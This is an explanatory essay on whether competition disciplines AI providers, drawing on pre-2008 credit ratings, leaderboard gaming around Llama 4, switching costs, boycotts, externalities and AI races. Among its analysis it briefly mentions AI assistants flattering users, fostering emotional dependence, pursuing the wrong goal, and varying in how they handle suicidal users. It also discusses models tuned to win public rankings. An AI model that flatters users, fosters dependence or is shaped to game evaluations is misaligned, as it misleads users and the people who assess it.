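Buying AI on behalf of others sometimes works well. A hospital that buys AI to read scans may judge the product far better than patients could, because it employs radiologists who can test it. The hospital also has a reason to test it, since patients can sue if the AI misses tumours.

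An employer has weaker reasons to care if its hiring software rejects good applicants. Suppose 200 people apply for ten jobs, 40 of them would do the work well, and the software wrongly rejects 20 of those 40. The employer can still fill every job with a good candidate from the other 20, so it doesn't notice the fault and has no reason to pay for better software. If good applicants were scarce, the same fault would leave jobs unfilled and the employer would want it fixed.

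Schools want their pupils to learn, but they may judge a tutoring program by test scores and by how much marking it saves teachers. Pupils rarely choose the software, and changing schools to avoid it would be a drastic step.

An insurer may profit from its AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $2,000 each, and one patient in ten successfully appeals. The insurer keeps $1.8 million. Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so they can't easily switch insurers. AI vendors compete to please the insurer, much as credit rating agencies once competed to please the bond issuers who paid them. A vendor with more accurate software might find it harder to sell.

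People usually have no alternative to a public body. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. State officials later reviewed about 22,000 accusations made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. MiDAS was much simpler than current AI, but the people it accused had no other agency to turn to, and the penalties brought in money for the state. Correcting the fault took lawsuits and official reviews.

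## Credit rating agencies before 2008

Unlike the people whom Michigan's software accused of fraud, the buyers of American mortgage securities before 2008 were in a strong position. Most were banks, insurers and pension funds that employed financial experts and could refuse to buy. But they relied on credit ratings as a proxy for safety, and the sellers had learned to get high ratings for securities that weren't safe.

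### From home loans to AAA

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's scale runs from AAA, for an extremely strong capacity to repay, down to D, for default, and ratings of BBB and above count as investment grade. Borrowers, known as issuers, pay for the ratings, and investors read them free. Agencies used to charge investors but switched in the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, as Becker and Milbourn note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011).

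To make a mortgage security, a bank pools many home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. Repayments go first to the senior tranche, and losses fall first on the lowest one, so even a pool of risky loans can support a large AAA tranche. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, reported that banks put many of the lower tranches into new pools, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and divided those into tranches too. Most of the resulting debt was again rated AAA.

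The safety of a senior tranche depends on how often the bonds in the pool default together. Suppose a CDO holds ten equal bonds, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The senior tranche is the last 60% of the pool to take losses, so it loses money only if at least five bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 0.16%, or 1 in 600.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the whole country. If they do, each bond has a 55% chance of default, and otherwise it has a 5% chance. Each bond's overall risk hasn't changed:

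0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%

But the chance that at least five bonds default is now 7.4%. An agency could know the risk of every bond exactly and still understate the risk to the senior tranche by a factor of 45. Records from years of rising house prices would be unlikely to reveal the mistake.

### Designing securities to pass

Investors accept less interest on AAA debt, so a bank made more money from a CDO when more of it was rated AAA. Making that debt safer than the rating required cost the bank money without bringing in any more.

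Banks could also see roughly where the threshold was. CDO designers had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for it. They could then adjust the tranches or choose different loans until the CDO just passed. If a model used only borrowers' average credit score, for example, the cheapest pool that passed would tend to be risky in ways an average doesn't show.

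The agencies also gave higher ratings than their own models implied. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings that one leading agency gave 916 CDOs with the output of its main model. In the 2009 draft of the paper, they report that the AAA share of a CDO was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied, and that 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward. Before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down.

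Neither the CDO manager's experience nor insurance or other protections for investors explained the agency's adjustments, though these could be good reasons to depart from a model. The adjustments were largest where the AAA share under the model was lowest. In the lowest fifth of CDOs, the share was 42.6% under the model, and the agency raised it to 69.4%. In the highest fifth, it was 85.3%, and the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had kept to its model and its default standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

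### What the agencies earned and what they had to lose

Angelides (2010) reports in *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* that Moody's revenue from rating complex securities grew by 523% from 1998 to 2007. In 2006, Moody's gave its AAA rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities, and it later downgraded 83% of them. When the mass downgrades began in July 2007, house prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

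Downgrades overstate the eventual losses. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. CDOs built from the lower tranches did far worse.

The agencies had a lot to lose. Moody's had operating margins above 50% for six years running, and its executives often said that reputation mattered more than revenue. Klein and Leffler's theory implies that margins this high should discourage cheating. However, many corporate bonds mature ten or twenty years after agencies first rate them, so evidence about the ratings' accuracy arrives slowly. Becker and Milbourn add that a temporary boom makes cheating more tempting, because current profits are large compared with the future profits that honesty would protect.

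Froeba (2010), who had worked at Moody's, testified that analysts there lost their jobs for describing risks accurately. He cited a newspaper report that one manager had quadrupled Moody's market share in home-loan securities by replacing nearly all the analysts in the group. Someone at S&P complained of "a kind of Stockholm syndrome" towards the biggest issuers in an August 2006 email, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published. These are anecdotes, and the agencies' defenders pointed out that regulators had searched more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

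### Whether a third competitor helped

The rating agency Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to measure how competition affected the ratings of S&P and Moody's.

Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

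Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where default was hard to predict. They found that companies' accounts predicted defaults no worse where Fitch was strong. But in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. Whether competition did harm in corporate bonds is therefore disputed.

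Competition has also improved ratings in some settings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began competing with a monopolist. Other research found that competition made stock analysts' forecasts more accurate. Investors pay indirectly for these forecasts and soon learn whether they were right.

### Shopping for a rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models why competition between agencies might backfire. In the model, an agency forms an imperfect opinion of whether a security is good or bad. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. The agency therefore earns a fee only for good ratings.

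If the agency gives a good rating to a security it believes is bad, and the security defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. Let φ be the fee, e the chance that the agency's opinion is correct, p the chance that a bad security defaults, and ρ the value of the agency's future profits. The agency lies if

φ > e × p × ρ

Suppose the fee is $1 million, e is 90% and p is 20%. The agency will be honest only if its future profits are worth more than about $5.6 million. In a boom, when even bad borrowers can usually refinance, p might fall to 5%, and the future profits would have to be worth more than $22 million.

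How much an issuer will pay for a false rating depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues call these investors "trusting". They might be professionals, such as pension fund managers whose pay depends only slightly on how their investments perform.

A second agency gives issuers another chance to get a good rating, even if both agencies are honest. Suppose each mistakes a bad security for a good one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them gives a bad security a good rating is

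1 − 0.9² = 19%

The issuer publishes the good rating and refuses to buy the other, a practice called ratings shopping. This nearly doubles the share of bad securities that trusting investors see with a good rating. *Rating-Shopping* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) links the practice to complexity, since agencies disagree more about complicated securities, which gives issuers a wider choice of ratings.

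Two published ratings give investors more information than one, and each agency has less to gain by lying because the second good rating adds less than the first. But in a broad range of cases, ratings shopping outweighs these benefits, and the market works less well with two agencies than with one.

Evidence on CDOs suggests that shopping wasn't the whole problem. If issuers were hiding bad ratings, tranches with two published AAA ratings should have been safer than tranches with one. Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that they were less safe, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. They also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. It seems that issuers were choosing between agencies, and that the agencies were also changing their opinions to win business.

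### Other explanations

Another explanation is that regulation, rather than the market, created the demand for inflated ratings. Many pension and money market funds could hold only investment-grade debt. American banks needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages they held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities. A bank could therefore gain from an AAA rating even if it doubted the rating was accurate. From 1975, regulators also recognized only certain agencies' ratings for these purposes, which kept competitors out. These rules weaken the case as evidence against free markets, but they also help explain why the agencies competed on leniency, so regulation and competition may both be to blame.

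The agencies explained their ratings as honest error. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive told the Senate that the 2006 loans had at first performed as expected, and that its AAA securities could have withstood anything but an unprecedented downturn. Many bankers evidently believed the ratings too. Merrill Lynch kept $55 billion of supposedly super-safe mortgage securities on its own books, and the losses helped end its independence. A firm that knew these securities were bad would hardly have kept so many, though individual bankers might have, since they had already collected their bonuses. But honest error doesn't explain why the agency in Griffin and Tang's study nearly always departed from its model in the direction issuers preferred.

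Investors may also have known that the ratings were generous and not minded. AAA mortgage securities paid more interest than other AAA debt, so a fund manager could report a higher return while obeying the rules. McDaniel told his board in 2007 that ratings quality had "surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors didn't want downgrades. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark. This explanation fits buyers of the safest CDO tranches less well. Research that Griffin and Tang cite found that the extra interest on those tranches was much too small for the risk, so anyone who understood the risk had better investments available.

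The commission's majority put more weight on uncritical trust in the ratings, concluding that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. It called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Four of the commission's ten members dissented from the report, according to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

### After the crash

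Investors almost stopped buying new subprime mortgage securities in 2008, but the rating agencies fared much better. By 2011 Moody's revenue was back above its 2007 level, and the same three companies still issued the great majority of ratings. Companies and governments still needed ratings to sell ordinary bonds, and because all three agencies had made similar mistakes, issuers could not switch to a more reputable firm of the same size. S&P did not settle government lawsuits over its ratings until 2015, when it agreed to pay $1.375 billion. Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017.

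Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Congress considered radical changes to the system in which issuers pay for ratings, but left them out of its main 2010 financial reform law. The Senate had voted to have a public board assign a rating agency to each complex security, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. The law also told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Other rules require agencies to document who decided each rating and which issuers paid.

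Bolton and colleagues had analysed a different reform, in which issuers pay in advance regardless of the rating. In their model, this removes the agency's reason to lie but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for the best rating, so agencies must also publish every rating they produce. Guaranteed payment might make agencies careless, so someone would also have to supervise their methods.

*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share. But agencies still had an incentive to loosen their standards. In 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended S&P for a year from rating one kind of commercial mortgage security, after finding that S&P, which had been trying to win back business, had misled investors about how it loosened its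 criteria in 2011.

Similar worries have since arisen about private credit, which is lending by investment funds directly to companies. American life insurers hold many such loans and often rely on ratings that the public never sees. Staff at the insurance regulators' national association reassessed about a hundred of these investments and rated them, on average, nearly three notches (steps such as from A to A−) lower than the private agencies had. The sample was small, and the staff may have been too strict. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements warned that smaller agencies might have commercial reasons to give favourable ratings. The next month, UBS chairman Colm Kelleher said that insurers were shopping for ratings as banks had before 2008.

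### Ratings of AI models

AI companies have optimized for a public ranking in much the same way. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into a ranking that developers and investors follow closely.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which developers couldn't download. When the site tested the released version, it came 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

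Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. A company that does this and publishes only the best score is shopping for a rating, even if every vote is honest. If the 27 variants were equally good and random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after publication would shrink this error, but not the advantage of a variant that the company chose because voters like its style. The operators disputed parts of the study and said that any provider could test models privately.

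Like the credit rating agencies, the company behind the site now takes money from some of the firms it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to businesses, including AI developers. AI developers also know most public tests in advance and can train for them, as banks could design CDOs around the agencies' software.

Other features of AI evaluation make it easier to correct than credit ratings were. No law requires a company to buy a highly ranked model, and customers can ignore the ranking and run their own tests. Outsiders noticed the problem with Llama 4 within days, because anyone could download the released model and compare it with the one on the site. Investors in 2006 had no similar way to test how a CDO would fare if house prices fell nationwide, and buyers of long-range advice from an AI have no similar way to test that advice.

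## Whether dissatisfied customers can leave

A customer who finds a fault in an AI product can threaten the provider's revenue only if leaving is practical and a better alternative exists. The market objection's fourth premise assumes both conditions. AI seems to meet them easily, since anyone can open a rival chatbot in another browser tab.

### What it costs to change supplier

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by changing supplier. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the economics of these costs, which can be purely psychological. It cites an estimate that households behaved as if changing their breakfast cereal cost $3.43, more than the price of any brand.

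In their simplest model, firms can't commit to future prices. Suppose an AI assistant costs £100 a year to supply, all providers are equally good, and moving to a new one costs the customer £30 worth of time. In the second year a rival can't charge less than £100 without losing money, so the current provider can charge almost £130 and keep the customer. Every provider foresees this extra £30, and competition for new customers pushes the first year's price down to £70. If supply costs c₁ in the first year and c₂ in the second, and the switching cost is s, the prices are

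p₁ = c₁ − s and p₂ = c₂ + s

Customers overpay once they are captive, but they got an equally large discount earlier, so the two prices add up to c₁ + c₂, the same total they would have paid if switching were free.

Customers are harder to compensate for neglect than for a high price. Suppose a contract fixes the second year's price at £100, and the provider saves £10 by cutting corners in a way that costs the customer £30. The customer has no reason to leave, because moving would also cost £30. As with hidden harms, competition can return only the £10 the provider saved, by lowering the first year's price to £90, so the customer loses the other £20. Farrell and Klemperer assume that buyers know the quality of every product, so this can happen even to a customer who sees what the provider is doing.

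Competition for new customers gives some protection to customers who can't easily leave if everyone gets the same product at the same price, because a provider that neglected its existing customers would also put off new ones. Farrell and Klemperer note that firms with many existing customers care relatively less about winning new ones. AI companies are still gaining users quickly, so this protection is probably stronger now than it will be once most people have chosen an assistant.

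Network effects can also keep customers from leaving. They arise when a product becomes more useful to each person as others adopt it, as telephones did. Chatbots have weak network effects, since Ann's assistant works just as well if Ben uses a different one. The effects are stronger in an office where colleagues share an assistant's files and instructions, or where outside developers write add-ons only for the most popular system. Farrell and Klemperer point out that in markets with strong network effects, buyers may all rationally choose the firm that could offer the best quality, even if it never does.

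### Leaving one faulty product for another

Switching suppliers does little good if they all have the same fault. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Suppose three AI providers have a million customers each, and every year a tenth of each provider's customers leave dissatisfied and divide equally between the other two. Each provider loses 100,000 customers and gains 100,000, so no provider's revenue falls, and the customers keep moving instead of staying to complain.

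But a provider that fixes the fault would benefit greatly from the same movement of customers. In a year, it would keep the 100,000 customers it used to lose and still gain 100,000 from its rivals, so it would grow by 10%. The fault would persist only if providers don't know how to fix it, customers can't recognize the fix, or the fault attracts customers as well as driving them away.

The leading models could plausibly share faults. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) notes that they rely on largely overlapping training data, similar designs and related alignment methods. Companies may also copy one another's popular features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) observes that in autumn 2025 a growing number of companies seemed to be strengthening the personality traits that users had liked in GPT-4o, though its main example is OpenAI, which made GPT-4o.

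The models differ widely in other behaviour. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts refused outside help and then changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended help again in 1.3% of these conversations and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 99.3%. Yet Gemini asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject, while GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 90.7%. Customers therefore have a choice, but it isn't obvious which chatbot they should prefer, and hardly anyone tests for this before choosing one.

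### How often customers move

Software developers can easily switch between models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied usage from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. New models gained users within weeks. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its customers came mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of rival companies' models did not obviously fall. Two new Gemini models from Google grew quickly without visibly taking customers from other models.

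Fradkin also found that four popular apps each used a mix of models, which suggests that no single model was best for everything. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its customers even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less and scored higher on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and scored 60.4%, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Customers may have valued something the test missed, or they may have stayed out of habit. Fradkin's data don't show which, and they leave out people who use ChatGPT and similar apps directly.

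Ordinary users also often use more than one AI chat service. In a small survey from March 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 17.6% of respondents used just one. Someone who already has two assistants can drop one with almost no effort.

Large companies have changed their spending substantially. According to Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. The Decoder reports that a survey of 100 large companies by another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave OpenAI about 56% of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and each survey put the investor's own company first, which may not be a coincidence.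 A third survey, of about 500 respondents, found that the share of companies using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, while OpenAI's share fell to 56% from a peak of 62% in September 2025, according to SaaStr. These shares total more than 100%, so some companies must use both.

Among companies that changed models in 2024, the most common reason was security and safety (46%), just ahead of price (44%), according to Menlo figures quoted by Willison (2024). This gives the market objection some support, though "security" probably refers largely to keeping company data private, which has little to do with whether an AI pursues the wrong goal.

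Estimates of the consumer market vary with the measure used. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) counts users, Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) counts website visits, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) counts sessions across websites and apps.

| What the estimate counts | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
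|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
| Website visits | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Website and app sessions | September | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | EconoTimes |

The estimate of users appears to count a person with two assistants twice, so ChatGPT's share falls when one of its users tries Gemini, even if that person keeps using ChatGPT every day. This helps explain how ChatGPT could lose share and still dominate sessions. A company can also lose share without losing customers. ChatGPT's user count grew throughout the year, and much of its rivals' growth may have come from people new to AI.

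### The boycott of ChatGPT

In late February 2026, Anthropic declined to work on the US Department of War's terms, and OpenAI signed an agreement with the department. Many ChatGPT users were angry. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the data company Sensor Tower that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store that Saturday. OpenAI amended the agreement within days to add limits on domestic surveillance.

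The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% that Saturday and by another 5% on Sunday. But the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so the usual weekend lull probably explains much of the fall. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT led every day after that (Huang, 2026, *State of AI 2026*). Deletions stayed high into the middle of the month.

The boycott's organizers claimed 2.5 million supporters. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this figure included people who had only promised to stop using the app or had shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of the 900 million weekly users it had at the time.

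Claude gained more than ChatGPT lost, at least in proportion. Huang puts Claude's share of the American market at nearly 14% in May 2026, up from 4.4% a year earlier. In surveys by Epoch AI, a research group, the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.3% in early April. The first of these surveys took place several days after the boycott began, and each found fewer than a hundred Claude users, so they can't show how many people switched to Claude because of the boycott. ChatGPT had also been losing market share for other reasons. Its share of app use had already dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

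The episode shows that AI customers can leave in large numbers within days. But they were reacting to a widely reported decision, and a well-known rival had just made the opposite one. If the problem were a subtle fault in the answers, customers would have neither news coverage to alert them nor an obvious rival to switch to.

### What keeps customers where they are

An assistant that remembers its user's work, health and family gives better answers than one that doesn't, so users find it harder to leave. A company can therefore make switching difficult without intending to trap anyone.

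Switching models takes more work for a business than for an individual. A firm that has built a model into its claims handling must rewrite instructions, repeat its tests, check the new system's security and retrain its staff. Andreessen Horowitz reports that switching costs are rising and that many companies still use older OpenAI models because these "work well enough". Contracts add to the cost if a company has paid for a year in advance or earns loyalty discounts. AI agents that write software may eventually do much of the work of switching, which would make it easier.

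Some assistants come with products people already use. Microsoft sells Copilot with its office software, and Huang attributes part of Gemini's growth to its place in Android phones. A customer can ignore a bundled assistant and pay for another, but a better rival has to be worth its full price, while the bundled one seems free. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has had more trouble holding its share on the web, where people can try a rival without installing anything, than in its app.

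Emotional attachment is the hardest of these barriers to measure. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5's release on a Reddit forum involved emotional engagement, though such engagement accounts for only about 1.8% of ChatGPT use. People with strong feelings are more likely to post, so the 30.5% figure is weak evidence about typical users. But if an AI harms customers by making them emotionally dependent, those it harms most will also find it hardest to leave. During the #Keep4o protest, some attached users looked for other ways to access GPT-4o.

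### Taking memories along

Data portability, the ability to take one's data to a competitor, makes switching somewhat easier. The European Union's general data protection law lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in machine-readable form and pass it to another company. European regulators interpret this right as covering a user's recorded activity but not the conclusions a company has drawn from it. An AI assistant's conclusions about a user, such as that they understand statistics or prefer blunt criticism, may be the valuable part. For businesses, the EU's Data Act requires cloud suppliers to help customers move, and from January 2027 it is due to ban switching charges.

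Providers that want new customers have a reason to make switching easy. Anthropic released a tool for importing memories into Claude at about the time of the boycott. The user asks the old assistant to write down what it remembers and pastes the result into Claude. This takes minutes, but it transfers a summary instead of the full history, and the quality of the summary depends on the old assistant. The summary could also carry over a fault such as flattery, since a note that the user likes encouragement may lead Claude to flatter them from the start.

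### Few providers to choose from

According to Huang's figures, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. With so few firms, a mistake that two or three of them share affects almost all users.

Competition authorities have concentrated on keeping rival products available to customers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, could make it harder for the developers to switch cloud suppliers. In September, the judge in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly barred the company from exclusive deals to distribute Gemini. In October, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gained special powers over Google's search business, including its AI summaries, but left out the Gemini assistant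 for the time being. In December, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

Such measures can preserve a choice of providers and the chance that one will offer something better, but they can't ensure that any does.

### Doing without AI

A customer who distrusts every provider could stop using AI, but this may be much harder than switching assistants. Farrell and Klemperer note that a buyer may have "no real choice because of what others have done".

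Suppose a translator does 8 pages a day at £20 each and earns £160. AI then lets her and every other translator do 20 pages a day, and the price falls to £10 a page. She now earns £200 a day with AI and would earn £80 without it. Giving it up would cost her £120 a day, even though she earned £160 without it before anyone had it. She can easily switch AI providers, but that won't help if they all make the same subtle errors. A few clients may pay extra for work done without AI, provided they can tell the difference or trust her word.

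Private users have less at stake, but they can't avoid AI entirely either. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) notes that someone can cancel ChatGPT and still encounter AI in search engines, email, banking and phones. People can more easily stop using AI for one purpose, but only if they know which uses do harm. For example, a parent might let a child use a chatbot to practise French but not to write essays.

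## Harms to outsiders and races between firms

People who don't use AI can still be harmed by other people's use of it. The market objection's fifth premise is that the harm from a bad AI falls on the customers who chose it. When the harm falls on outsiders, who have no subscription to cancel, customers may be delighted with an AI that does more harm than good.

Suppose a roofing company pays an AI provider to phone households and sell them repairs. There are a million households, and a call is worth anything from 0 to 20 cents to the company, with all values equally common. The provider charges 2 cents a call, which covers its costs and a normal profit. The company makes the 900,000 calls worth more than 2 cents and gains an average of 9 cents on each, or $81,000. But each call also takes time and patience that the household values at 12 cents on average, so households lose $108,000. The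 company is satisfied and the provider is profitable, but everyone together is $27,000 worse off. A rival provider couldn't win the company's business by offering an AI that made fewer calls to spare the households.

### Charging for harm and bargaining over it

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) charging whoever causes a harm an amount equal to it. If the roofing company had to pay an extra 12 cents a call, it would make only the 300,000 calls worth more than 14 cents. Those calls are worth 17 cents on average, which is 3 cents more than their price plus the harm to households, so a ban would lose a total gain of $9,000. But the government has to know that the harm is 12 cents, and it would have much more trouble estimating the harm from an AI that weakens people's judgment than from one that interrupts their dinner.

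Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people could solve such problems themselves if bargaining cost nothing and the law made their rights clear. Suppose the company would gain 8 cents by making a call, and the household would accept the call for 12 cents. If the household has the right to refuse calls, the company won't pay 12 cents for permission. If the company has the right to call, the household can pay it 10 cents not to. The company doesn't make the call in either case, but the law determines whether the household has to pay to prevent it.

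Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free. Suppose an AI system earns a company $200,000 by doing $1 of harm to each of a million people. They would gain by jointly paying the company $500,000 to stop, but each would prefer to let the others pay. If organizing them cost $5 per person, it would cost more than the harm. People who don't know that an AI has harmed them can't bargain, and neither can people who aren't born yet, even if a company today weakens the courts and legislatures they will rely on.

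### Kinds of harm to outsiders

Some outsiders are hurt in accidents. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She had never chosen Uber, and nothing she did as a customer could have made its cars safer.

Other harms come from customers who use AI to commit crimes. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which they used AI to fake the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. The software worked well for the criminals using it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

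A lawful business can also buy AI that benefits it at other people's expense. Many American landlords set rents with software from RealPage. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the software used landlords' private data to help them avoid competing with one another. White House economists estimated that this cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. RealPage denied wrongdoing and later settled. If the estimate is roughly right, landlords had a financial reason to keep using the software.

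AI can also overload something that many people share. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks. Each story took its sender almost no money or effort, but the editors had to sort through them all, and human writers temporarily lost a place to sell their work. The common loss in Pinter's model is similar, because each firm's AI adds a little to a risk that every firm bears.

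In all these cases, someone could at least identify the damage. Bengio and colleagues also cover "systemic risks", including effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI becomes more capable quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A government would face the same dilemma in deciding how much to charge AI companies for slow, widespread harms.

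### Products that buyers wish nobody had

Sometimes the outsiders are also customers. A student may use an app mainly because everyone else does, and would be happier if it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this by offering American college students money to deactivate their social media accounts for four weeks.

| Average amount | TikTok | Instagram |
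|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave while others stayed | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for others to leave | $67 | $39 |

The second row suggests that TikTok's existence made its users worse off, and that they stayed because being the only one to leave would be worse still. The first row alone would imply that TikTok was worth $59 a month to them. College students may feel this pressure to stay more than most people do. But where the pressure exists, competition cannot remove it, because no company can sell its customers a guarantee that nobody else will have the product either.

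AI could create the same trap at work. Suppose AI had pushed the earlier translator's price down to £7 a page instead of £10. She would earn £140 a day with AI and £56 without it, compared with £160 before anyone had it. She would willingly pay for AI and still wish that nobody had it. However, her clients would pay £7 for a page that used to cost them £20, so society as a whole may well be better off. Such a trap causes a net loss to society only if the people caught in it lose more than others gain.

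### Why AI companies might race

AI companies can end up developing AI less carefully than they would all prefer, because each fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, sets out when ordinary incentives should be enough to make companies careful. The company and its customers must both know how safe the product is. Customers must prefer safer products and act on that preference, and the company must care about its dealings with them over many years. Where these conditions fail, liability law and regulation can supply some of the missing information and incentives.

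Harm to outsiders weakens the incentives even when customers are well informed. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Pedestrians had some protection because drivers want good brakes for their own sake. Renters have no similar protection from software that sets their rent, because the landlords who use it don't share their interest in lower rents.

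Safety work also takes time. The first company to develop a technology may get patents, scarce computer chips and customers who find it hard to switch later, and the more these are worth, the more a company stands to lose by slowing down. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes, which gives companies less reason to race. They also expect companies to cooperate more readily if they trust one another, gain little by cheating and lose little when someone else cheats. Cooperation is also more likely if all the companies gain a lot from it and lose a lot without it.

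### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

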